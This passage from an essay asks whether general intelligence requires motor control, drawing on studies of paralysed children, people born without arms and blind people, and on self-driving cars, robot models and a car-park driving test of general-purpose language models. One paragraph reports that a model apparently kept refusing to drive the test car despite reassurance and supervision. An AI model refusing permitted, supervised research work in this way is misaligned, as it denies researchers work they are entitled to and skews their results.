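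Chen and colleagues start from a common definition: a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Story argues in a comment that, because they chose human tasks as the standard, they can't dismiss motor control as an anthropocentric demand. If motor control is one of the core human cognitive abilities, the alien lacks general intelligence by their own definition, however clever it is.

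This succeeds against the charge of bias. It does less damage to the conclusion, because "almost all" allows exceptions, and a mind that could do everything except control a body would still do almost everything. Story also needs to show that motor control is too central to be one of the exceptions. The best place to look for evidence is among people who grew up with very little motor control.

### Children who have hardly ever moved

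Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In type 1, among the most severe forms, symptoms appear within the first six months, and untreated children never sit up without support. Most used to die before they were two. Even before the first drugs arrived, better help with breathing and feeding allowed some to live much longer, so a small group of children have gone through childhood without crawling, walking or playing with toys in the usual way.

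*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reported on 22 untreated children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, aged 3 to 11, at a hospital in Milan. Ordinary intelligence tests require a child to handle small objects, build something or use a pen. The Milan team used a test of visual puzzles, in which the child picks the missing piece of a pattern from six options. An examiner pointed to each option in turn, and the child signalled yes or no in any reliable way, such as by moving the eyes or eyebrows.

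The children's median IQ was 120, and the lowest was 100. Ten had such severe forms of the disease that they had never been able to hold up their heads, but their median IQ was the same as that of the other twelve. IQ had essentially no correlation with movement scores (0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match). Thirteen children completed a grammar test by choosing the picture that matched a spoken sentence, and their median score was at the 50th percentile. The children's speech, however, was badly impaired and closely correlated with movement (0.83), so anyone who judged their intelligence by how they talked would have greatly underestimated it.

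The figure of 120 is poor evidence that the children were cleverer than average. The study had no control group, tested only one kind of reasoning, and excluded children who had no reliable way to say yes or no. An examiner who knows the answer can also give it away by accident, for instance by pausing. But these problems would have to be very large to hide a serious intellectual disability in all 22 children.

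Other studies have found cognitive impairment in children with type 1. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and adds two cases, both children with IQs of 40 or below. In one study it covers, 12 children with type 1 did worse than 12 healthy children at matching pairs. Another found cognitive deficits in 11 of 20 treated children. A German study of 96 children and adolescents with types 1 to 3 found normal intelligence, but its sample was not very representative, because 128 of the 261 patients on the original list had died, most of them with type 1, according to the systematic review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*.

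The newest evidence suggests that fine motor skills may matter more for cognition than general motor function. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 children with type 1, aged 18 to 30 months, who had received one of the new drugs. Their median cognitive score was 85, where 100 is normal. Children with better fine motor skills, such as grasping, tended to have higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65), even after adjustment for general motor function. General motor function had no significant correlation with cognition.

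Biagi and colleagues suggest that handling objects may help a young mind to develop. That is plausible, but some of the cognitive items required the child to reach for things or handle them, and the team used the test in its standard form. A child with weak hands could therefore lose marks on both scales for the same reason. The researchers answer that the cognitive items gave credit for reaching the goal, regardless of speed or style. This reduces the problem, but not for a child who can't reach the goal at all. The disease may also affect the brain directly. One of the two children described by Yang and colleagues had abnormal signals in the brain's white matter, which a lack of practice handling objects would not explain.

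The untreated children in Milan moved much less than the treated toddlers, yet they scored much higher. The two groups took different tests at different ages, so the comparison can't show that movement does no good, but it is some evidence against the idea that intelligence simply grows with the amount a child moves.

When asking whether someone who has barely moved *can* have normal intelligence, we should give one clear success more weight than several failures. A child with type 1 might do badly because of tiredness, an unsuitable test or a direct effect of the disease. It is much harder to explain how a child without normal intelligence could solve difficult puzzles, answering by raising an eyebrow.

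### Knowing about things one cannot do or see

A more specific theory is that we understand other people's actions by silently imitating them in our own motor system. If so, people born without arms should have trouble understanding what others do with theirs. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) tested this in eight experiments. People with missing or severely shortened arms could predict, understand and remember arm movements as efficiently as other people, though results varied somewhat between individuals.

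The same researchers later tested more people and partly changed their minds. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023), eight people born without normal arms and 27 controls watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. Each clip was very short at first and then became longer. The eight did not need longer clips than the controls to recognise the actions.

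The researchers then showed an actor's movements as 12 moving dots. The seven of the eight participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, against 14 for the controls. They did about as well as the controls on actions that didn't depend on the arms, with a median of 18 against 17. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. In ordinary video, both groups recognised more than 19 of the 20 arm actions on average.

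Having arms therefore seems to help people interpret arm movements when the picture is poor, but is not necessary in normal conditions. Faces may work in a similar way. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently, although they have never made them.

These results count against the idea that a mind can't understand physical life unless it has performed the same movements itself. But a language model that can describe driving well can't be assumed to be able to drive, because recognising an action is much less than being able to perform it. Someone who can always tell when a person is playing the violin may be unable to play a note.

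People who are blind from birth can move, but studying them helps show how much a person can learn second-hand. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 of them and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. The blind participants' answers correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 between two sighted groups. When the researchers asked for reasons, one sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person reasoned that the books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

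A version of GPT-4 trained only on text reached a correlation of 0.5 with both the blind and the sighted participants. A system with no senses can evidently learn a good deal about how things look from language alone.

It also leaves gaps. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with two sighted groups. According to a summary in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, everyone agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows, perhaps because people seldom mention how the two compare. No one would call this gap in knowledge a limit on general intelligence, though.

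### The Helen-Hawking model

Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who contributed to the book that gave AGI its name, and his co-author Jovanović propose a "Helen-Hawking model of AGI" in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). The model is named after Hawking and Helen Keller, the American author who was deaf and blind. Such a system would think as well as a person without needing a person's sharp senses or dexterity. It would still need some way to observe the world and act on it, but a computer screen, keyboard and mouse would be enough.

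The lives of Hawking and Keller support slightly less than the name implies. Hawking could see and hear, and Keller could walk and had skilful hands. Neither lacked both rich senses and free movement, so we can't combine their cases to conclude that a person lacking both could have become so accomplished.

Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev (2023), in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue that Helen Keller's education doesn't show that language can make up for a missing body, because she learned through touch after losing her sight and hearing at 19 months. They also urge caution about the Soviet Union's "Zagorsk experiment", in which four deaf-blind students graduated in psychology from Moscow State University. Official accounts said that all four had been completely deaf and blind from birth, but they had learned to speak before losing their sight and hearing,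 and each retained some sight or some hearing. Two could see well enough to travel around the city on public transport.

These facts rule out Keller and the Zagorsk students as examples of minds built from language alone. But Efimov and colleagues define AGI as the ability of a robot to achieve its goals in four settings, one of which is physical and non-verbal. Hawking could have achieved very little in that setting without help. Evidence that touch was important to Keller's education is relevant to how a mind develops, but it can't justify a definition that would exclude Hawking.

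Voss and Jovanović require little equipment, and current systems already have it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can operate a computer. Voss and Jovanović criticized the language models of 2023 for getting nearly all their knowledge in advance and being unable to keep learning in real time. In the Helen-Hawking model, a machine can reach AGI without hands, but an inability to learn from what happens on the screen is a serious obstacle.

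Anyone who can use a screen and keyboard can also steer a robot remotely, at least slowly. So even a machine that works only through a screen and keyboard could take a physical test if someone connected it to a robot, and its designers would have no obvious reason to refuse the test.

### Learning to control whatever one is connected to

People with severe paralysis can perform physical tasks when they have a suitable interface. Of the 22 children studied by Zappa and colleagues, 15 used powered wheelchairs. Eight of them used a miniature joystick, and seven used a very light switch with scanning, in which the controls offer one option after another until the user picks one. At least three of the 15 had never been able to hold up their heads, since only 12 of the 22 children ever had.

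Steering along a corridor is much easier than driving through a busy junction, and Zappa and colleagues don't say how well the children steered or how long they took to learn. Still, a child who can make only tiny movements may be able to use a wheelchair like these to cross a room and choose where to stop, so "cannot move" does not mean "cannot do anything physical".

This suggests a weaker requirement than physical skill, which is that a general intelligence should be able to learn to control whatever it is connected to, given a suitable interface and about as much practice as a person would need. The mathematician who was paralysed at forty could meet this requirement with an adapted wheelchair. She would not lose marks for her injury, as she would if motor skills were simply added to a test of AGI. The phrase about actuators in the forecasting question about the model car relies on a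 similar idea.

Even this weaker requirement would exclude some people if applied strictly. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) discuss patients with apraxia, a disorder that affects the ability to carry out actions although basic movement and sensation are intact. The problem is in the brain, so a better joystick might not help. Many of these patients have other cognitive problems, but some can still name and recognise actions normally. One patient, J.R., found it increasingly hard to perform actions over three years as parts of the brain that control movement wasted away. J.R. still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did.

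Recognising actions is a long way from general intelligence. But if someone like J.R. could also reason, learn new subjects and hold a conversation as well as before, it would be strange to say they had stopped being generally intelligent because they could no longer learn to use a joystick. It makes more sense to treat learning to control things as one of many abilities that contribute to generality. A system without it would be less general in that respect, and how much this mattered would depend on what else it could learn.

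### What the human cases leave open

Nobody has to follow common usage, but a definition of "general intelligence" that excluded Hawking and the children in Milan would not match what most people mean by the term. Their cases therefore count against any rule that a general intelligence must be able to move well. They don't rule out the weaker requirement that it be able to learn to control something, at least as one ability among many, because nearly all of these people had learned to do so.

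On the question of evidence, they support the argument about dolphins. The Milan study is a particularly good example because the children would have looked far less able on a standard test. But it doesn't help with the harder case of a machine that has good controls and still fails.

The developmental question stays open, because none of these people grew up without both senses and action.

| Who | What they lacked | What they still had |
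|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking | Almost all movement in later life | Sight, hearing and a childhood with a working body |
| Children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1 | Sitting, walking and, in many cases, usable speech | Sight, hearing, small movements and usually a few months before symptoms |
| People born without normal arms | Ordinary use of the arms | Sight and, in seven of eight cases, legs |
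| People born blind | Sight | Hearing, touch and movement |
| Helen Keller | Sight and hearing from 19 months | Touch and movement |

The children with spinal muscular atrophy come closest to a test of the developmental question, but they still fall well short of one. The first signs of their disease appeared at an average age of 4.4 months, so most had some time to kick and reach. Later, a child who couldn't pick up a toy could still look at it, signal to a parent and see what happened next. This is the kind of feedback Conner had in mind, although someone else moved the toy. The children also had human brains, which evolved in animals that moved, while a language model has no such evolutionary history.

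## What does driving test, and what have self-driving cars shown?

Driving is probably the physical task people mention most often in arguments about AGI, and it is a good choice. Cars are less than 150 years old, so nobody has an evolved instinct for driving them, yet most adults in rich countries learn within months. Drivers also have to act in real time, unlike chess players, who can take another minute over a move. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 13 metres every second.

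Drivers, whether human or machine, also keep meeting situations that no instructor or engineer prepared them for. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, has described how a test car met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom.

### What a driver needs besides a car

Engineers usually split driving into four tasks. Suppose a ball rolls out between two parked cars. *Perception* is noticing the ball, the cars and the kerb. *Prediction* is expecting a child to run after the ball. *Planning* is deciding to slow down and leave more room, and *control* is braking hard enough to slow the car without losing grip.

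Control is the only part of driving that involves physical movement, and the car does nearly all of it. The driver supplies three signals, for the steering, the accelerator and the brake. Perception needs a view of the road, which cameras can provide. Hearing sirens and feeling the car slide also help, but hearing isn't essential, since deaf people drive. Prediction and planning don't require a body while driving, although having played with a ball as a child may make prediction easier.

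A video feed and three controls are enough to drive an automatic car, at least slowly, so an AI that has them can't fail for lack of a suitable body, as a dolphin might. A robot making coffee, however, might plausibly fail because its fingers can't open a stiff packet.

### LeCun's teenager

LeCun has for years compared self-driving cars with teenagers learning to drive. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he says that a beginner learns in about 20 hours, while the best self-driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples, plus millions of trials in virtual environments, and still drove less reliably than people. In *Interviews & Essays*, he estimates that machines need hundreds of thousands of hours if they imitate human drivers and millions if they learn by trial and error.

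Twenty hours is fairly low for a person learning to drive. British learners have typically needed about 45 hours of lessons and 22 of private practice, and California requires 50 hours of supervised practice from anyone under 18. New drivers also aren't very good. Per mile driven, Americans aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes as older drivers, though some of that comes from showing off rather than lack of skill.

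Waymo's driving hours can be roughly compared with a 17-year-old's waking hours. According to the safety page of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 13.6 million hours. The company had also reported about 20 billion miles of simulated driving by 2021, or about a billion hours at the same speed. A 17-year-old who has averaged 14 waking hours a day has been awake for about 87,000 hours.

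| What counts as experience | Person | Waymo | Waymo's hours per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the wheel, using LeCun's figure | 20 hours | 13.6 million hours | 680,000 |
| Time at the wheel, using the British average | 67 hours | 13.6 million hours | 200,000 |
| The person's whole waking life | 87,000 hours | 13.6 million hours | 160 |
| The same, with Waymo's simulated driving added | 87,000 hours | 1 billion hours | 12,000 |

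None of these ratios is quite right. Waymo's software had to drive well before the company removed the human driver, so the driverless miles come from a working service and don't measure how much practice the software needed first. Engineers also use much of the simulation to test the software rather than train it. Most of childhood teaches people nothing about driving, but some of it helps. By 17, they can judge how fast a bicycle is approaching, and they know that someone staring at a phone may step off the kerb. Chollet's measure would count that as prior knowledge.

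The two learners also reach different levels of skill. The teenager learns to drive well enough to get a licence, while Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver in the areas they serve (crash figures below). Nobody knows how much practice Waymo's software would have needed just to match a newly licensed 17-year-old.

Around 2019 the British start-up Wayve put cameras and learning software into a small electric car. According to New Atlas, the car learned to follow a lane in 20 minutes, mostly from a human driver taking the wheel whenever it made a mistake. After 20 hours of experience, the same number of hours LeCun cites, it could drive short distances on unfamiliar British roads, but it would not have passed a driving test.

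Some developers now try to give machines a substitute for the years people spend watching traffic as passengers. In *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift*, Herau (2026) describes training a system on millions of unlabelled dashcam clips before it learns to drive, and compares this to the feel for roads that people develop before they start driving. If this works well, it would shrink the gap in practice hours between machines and people without making the machine any better at learning in general.

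Engineers can copy a trained machine, an advantage the comparison leaves out. A million British learners need about 67 million hours of practice in total, roughly five times Waymo's total time on the road, because each learner starts from scratch. Waymo can install the same trained software in a million cars. That is an excellent reason to build robotaxis, but it isn't evidence of how quickly the software learns.

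LeCun seems right that people need far less driving practice than machines to reach a basic standard, even on generous assumptions. But the often-quoted contrast between 20 hours and millions exaggerates the gap, because it ignores what a teenager has already learned before starting to drive and how well the teenager and the machine end up driving.

### How far have driverless cars got?

LeCun complained in a July post that there were no level-5 cars. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines the levels, which describe how a person and a car share the driving.

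| Level | Who does the driving |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency |
| 1 | The person, with continuous help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed while the person supervises |
| 3 | The car, in certain conditions, but the person must take over on request |
| 4 | The car, in certain places or conditions, without needing a person to take over |
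| 5 | The car, anywhere a person could reasonably drive |

A higher automation level doesn't always mean a more capable car. A shuttle that can drive itself around one car park is level 4, while a car that can steer along any motorway in the country under supervision is level 2. The levels also don't depend on how the car learned to drive.

Waymo's robotaxis are level 4. In early September 2026, the company began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported a total of 14 cities. Las Vegas followed in mid-September. The total depends on how one counts neighbouring cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas before Las Vegas. In late October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company would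 expand five of its service areas within a week.

Passengers in California took 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In May 2023, Waymo was giving 10,000 rides a week across all its cities. Hubbard also found that the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

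Waymo introduces its cars to a new city in stages. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that for its planned launch in Munich, the company would first map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel. The car would then drive itself with a specialist on board, then carry employees with nobody at the wheel, and then carry a limited number of the public. The last stages can go quickly. In San Diego, Waymo was still preparing to send out cars without a specialist on 8 July, and by 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in the city could hail one.

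Waymo also prepares separately for new types of road and new vehicles. When it opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it called the final step before offering freeway rides to the public. It also put specialists back in the car when it moved its software to a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. A teenager can drive a borrowed car on the freeway the same afternoon they get their license, although doing so may be unsafe.

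These precautions don't prove that the software would fail without them, because a company with hundreds of thousands of passengers a week has good reasons to check more than a teenager's parents would. Getting a permit can also take longer than the engineering. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* that Waymo had planned to start its commercial service in London in September but had no permit by the middle of the month. Still, nobody has shown that the cars could manage without the maps and the staged testing, so Waymo's record is evidence of skill on prepared roads.

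### Are the cars safer than people?

A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers divided the number of crashes Waymo had reported to the federal road-safety regulator by the miles driven. They then used police reports and traffic data for ordinary passenger vehicles in those cities to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

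To match Waymo's driving, the estimate for human drivers leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Human drivers also often don't report crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report even light contact. For crashes with injuries, the researchers therefore raised the human figure, assuming that 32% go unreported.

According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. It also found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists or motorcyclists. The largest reduction, 96%, was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles had found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries, so the advantage has held up as the fleet has grown.

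Waymo has since applied the same method to its 271.3 million miles, now including Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. That is about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three serious ones instead of about 58. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so a Waymo hit from behind at a red light counts the same as one that runs into somebody. Nearly half of the injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, the type with one of the smallest reductions (48%).

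Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the correction explains only a small part of it. The serious-injury figure doesn't use the correction. The reductions also vary widely between cities, mainly because the human benchmark does. Waymo's injury crash rates were fairly similar, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the reductions were 90% and 65% because the estimated human rate was more than twice as high in San Francisco.

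Waymo has an interest in the answer, but the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) didn't rely on mileage. It compared the mix of crash types in driverless cars from every reporting company with the mix among human drivers. This can't show which group crashes more often, but it agrees with the Waymo study that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen especially far.

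Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The cars are also compared with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. An alert, sober adult would be harder to beat. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles is too few to say much about deaths alone. Still, these limits give little reason to doubt that Waymo drives more safely than people usually do on the streets where it operates.

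### Why a good driver need not be general

Waymo's cars drive well without any sign of general intelligence, although people once thought driving would need something close to human understanding. The cars can't do unrelated tasks, such as writing a shopping list. Chess programs likewise reached grandmaster level without general intelligence.

A fleet meets surprises much more often than a person does. Waymo reported in June that its total had been just over 220 million miles at the end of March. By the end of June it had reached 271.3 million, an increase of about 550,000 miles a day. Suppose some odd situation comes up once in every million miles. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would meet it about once in 74 years and would have to improvise. Waymo's fleet would meet it about every other day, and its engineers can study each case and prepare every car for the next one, so situations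 that demand adaptability from a person can become routine for the company.

Chollet therefore seems right to place even a level-5 car below human generality. Waymo hasn't quite reached level 5, since its cars drive only in prepared areas. LeCun largely agrees with Chollet. In an interview published as *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he said it was entirely possible to have "level-five autonomous cars without common sense".

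Driving skill isn't necessary for general intelligence either. Nobody could drive before there were cars, and many people can't now. When Waymo opened its service in Texas, it quoted representatives of blind people and people with epilepsy welcoming the chance to travel independently.

Quickly learning to drive would be much better evidence of general intelligence, if the learner had not been built for driving. Wayve's car learned quickly, but its designers had chosen the cameras, software and correction method specifically for driving.

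### General-purpose models at the wheel

For a long time researchers mostly tested language models on questions about driving. Wei (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, gave them theory questions like those learner drivers face and found that they often got right of way wrong. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* tested 12 models that could handle images on 19,200 pictures of traffic. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge instead of the picture, even when the picture was badly degraded or missing. Plausible answers therefore don't show that a model can perceive the road, which a driver must do.

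Those results are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But answering questions about driving is a different skill from driving. Models trained specifically to drive can do it well in simulation. SimLingo scored 85.94 in simulated traffic, the leading result in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). But training a language model to drive makes it another specialist, so SimLingo's score is little evidence of what an ordinary language model could learn.

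*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested that directly by connecting four general-purpose models to a real Toyota Corolla in a car park, without training any of them for the task. A model could view images from the car's forward cameras, choose a direction, steering amount, speed and duration, or stop the car. Other software turned these choices into movements of the steering wheel and pedals. The car kept following its last command while the model generated the next one, and a person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake.

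The 127-metre course was marked out with cones and had one left turn, two right turns and a parking area at the end. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation and was invited to reflect after each failure. The table shows how much of the course each model completed and the median time it took to issue a driving command after its previous action.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Time before a command |
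|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 seconds |

Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first corner, usually because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones it should be on. The car's equipment doesn't explain this failure of perception, since both lines of cones were visible. Sol treated the colours of the cones as marking the two sides of the lane. After its second attempt it identified this as the mistake, and it began the third with a stated plan to ignore the colours. It then drove straight ahead and ended up in the same place as before.

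On its first attempt, Astra sped up too early and began a right turn too late. It proposed slower, shorter movements. On the second attempt it followed its own advice, kept below one metre per second, checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13, and parked in the finishing area. It had driven only 67 metres before that. The result is small, but it is closer to what LeCun asked for than anything in Waymo's record, because a model that people use for mathematics and office work improved at driving through its own practice.

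This result is easy to overstate. Each model had one trial, and Astra succeeded on a course it had just seen, so it might have done worse on a different one. It took 4 minutes 44 seconds to finish, at roughly a slow walking pace. There was no traffic, so the test barely measured the ability to predict what other road users will do, which is much of what makes driving hard. Ramabadran and colleagues think the models had probably had little training related to driving, but outsiders can't check.

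Some of the equipment also held the models back. The car couldn't turn tightly, and the instructions were misleading about how it steered. They listed about a minute for a 90-degree turn at one metre per second and full steering, but the researchers' later measurements suggested about 25 seconds. Ramabadran and colleagues say a person would finish the course in well under a minute, but their estimate is for someone in an ordinary driving seat. At the top speed the controls allowed, 3.5 metres per second, the course takes at least 36 seconds even without slowing for the corners. A better comparison would give a beginner the same camera images and commands as the models.

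During development, Astra often refused to control a real car, and reassurance made the problem worse. When the instructions said that a licensed driver was ready to brake, it refused before touching the controls. When they told it to stop deliberating and just act, it drove in none of 16 conversations. It cooperated only after the researchers simplified the instructions and removed most reminders that the vehicle was real. If they had given up earlier, they would have recorded a score of zero for the only model that could finish the course. Anyone who tests a language model on a physical task therefore needs to rule out unwillingness as a reason for failure.

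## How well do today's models handle unfamiliar robots and rooms?

A car needs three signals from its driver. A robot arm with a simple gripper usually needs seven: three to position the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. A hand with fingers needs many more. The robot also has to touch things all the time, while a good driver avoids contact. Robots failed in unfamiliar kitchens for decades, and these kitchens are still difficult for them. But results improved quickly in 2026, and some of the best came from language models that nobody had adapted for robots.

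### Why is moving harder than mathematics?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts as well as an adult but couldn't see or move about as well as a one-year-old. People now use the term "Moravec's paradox" for the idea that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

The paradox doesn't apply to all movement. In *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026), Rachman, Lemon and Brady put the number of industrial robots in use at around five million. Most repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. They can repeat the same movement because each car arrives in the same place. Movement becomes difficult when things vary, for example when the mug is behind the teapot today and its handle points the other way.

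Moravec's own explanation was evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left few descendants. People have reasoned abstractly for a tiny fraction of that time. Picking up a mug feels easy because it relies heavily on inherited abilities that we use without noticing, whereas we inherited little that helps with algebra. This explains well why people misjudge how hard physical tasks are, but it explains less well why machines struggle with them, since engineers don't have to repeat what evolution did.

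The shortage of training data is a more direct obstacle. People have written down a great deal of what they think, but they hardly ever record the forces and joint angles they use to open a jar. Developers have to create such records, usually by paying people to operate robots for hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a robot model trained on 14,618 hours of robot data and 45,938 hours of video that people filmed from their own viewpoint. Together that is about as long as a 12-year-old has been awake. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, the model succeeded 13.94% of the time without further training. A version trained only on the robot data succeeded 11.48% of the time, so the video helped a little.

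Robots also have to act in real time, and they can't always undo a mistake the way a mathematician can cross out a bad line. A mug that slides off a worktop 90 centimetres high hits the floor in less than half a second. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue each command in the car park.

Scarce data and slow reactions are practical obstacles. Neither implies that picking up a mug takes more intelligence than proving a theorem.

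### From a picture to a movement

Many of the newest robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and outputs movements.

1. The cameras take a picture, and software divides it into small squares. The model converts each square into a list of numbers, and does the same with the pieces of the instruction. It usually also receives the current positions of the robot's joints.
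2. A neural network that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet combines all these lists. This is how the model can connect the word "mug" with one part of the picture, even if no robot has ever touched that mug.
3. The model puts out a movement as numbers. Google's RT-2, from 2023, chose each number from a scale of 256 steps. If the gripper can move up to five centimetres forwards or backwards, each step covers about 0.4 millimetres, and moving two centimetres forwards is roughly step 179. Many newer models start from random numbers and refine them over several rounds into a short, smooth sequence of movements.
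4. An ordinary controller works out what each motor has to do to carry out the movement.
5. The cameras take another picture and the cycle starts again.

The model learns to choose movements mainly by imitation. A person operates the robot while a computer records the pictures and the movements, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements for similar pictures. A well-known weakness of this method is that a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement will probably be worse.

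*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why models that control robots often reason less well than the language models they come from. The robot models are often smaller by a factor of hundreds or more, because developers lack computing power and robot data. Training on movements can also damage abilities the original model had.

### Learning from other robots

Laboratories used to train each robot mostly on its own recordings. In 2023 a collaboration called Open X-Embodiment pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and converted them to a common form, with a picture, an instruction and a gripper movement. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots.

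One robot can learn from another with a different arm because much of what a robot needs to learn doesn't depend on the arm. Mugs have handles, drawers slide outwards, and a gripper has to open before it can close around something. Once the model outputs where the gripper should go, ordinary software can often calculate the joint angles for a particular arm.

Pooling doesn't always work this well. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey, notes that experience can transfer between robots that share one network, but only a test can show whether it did. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) reports that one of Google DeepMind's models can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. Parada gives no success rates,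 so it is unclear how well the robots worked afterwards.

### Robots in homes they had never seen

The best-known test in new homes came from the American company Physical Intelligence in April 2025. Its model π0.5 learned household tasks from about 400 hours of recordings in about 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the internet. The company put wheeled robots with two arms in homes that were not in the training data and told them to clean a kitchen or bedroom. They put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket, in jobs that could last 10 to 15 minutes. The more homes the training data included, the better the model did in new ones. With about 100 homes, it did almost as well as a model trained in the test homes themselves.

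That is good evidence that a robot can cope with an unfamiliar room. *Physical AI* points out that the result doesn't show what would happen with a very different body, or if objects behaved in unfamiliar ways. A kitchen can be new to a robot even if nearly everything in it is of a familiar kind.

Its successor π\*0.6 also learned from practice. The robot attempted a task, people corrected some of its mistakes, and the company retrained the model on the results. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The robot folded laundry in real homes and made espresso on a professional machine. But it had practised making espresso beforehand, so its success there doesn't show that it could manage in a stranger's kitchen.

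Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a system that uses two models. One talks to people, plans the steps and checks for mistakes, while a vision-language-action model controls the robot's movements. The planner can work out the next step while the robot is still acting, which reduces delays from slow planning.

On 10 November Google DeepMind released a new model for the moving part, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable so far. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives figures for individual tasks:

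| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

Google tested the model on more than 200 tasks, and its success rate rose by 30% to 100% (a doubling), depending on the type of task. These were laboratory results, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers with 96% success, though Google didn't disclose the number of attempts. These results show clear progress in skill, but they are weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar situations, because a better score on a task could come from more practice at that task.

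### Language models at the controls

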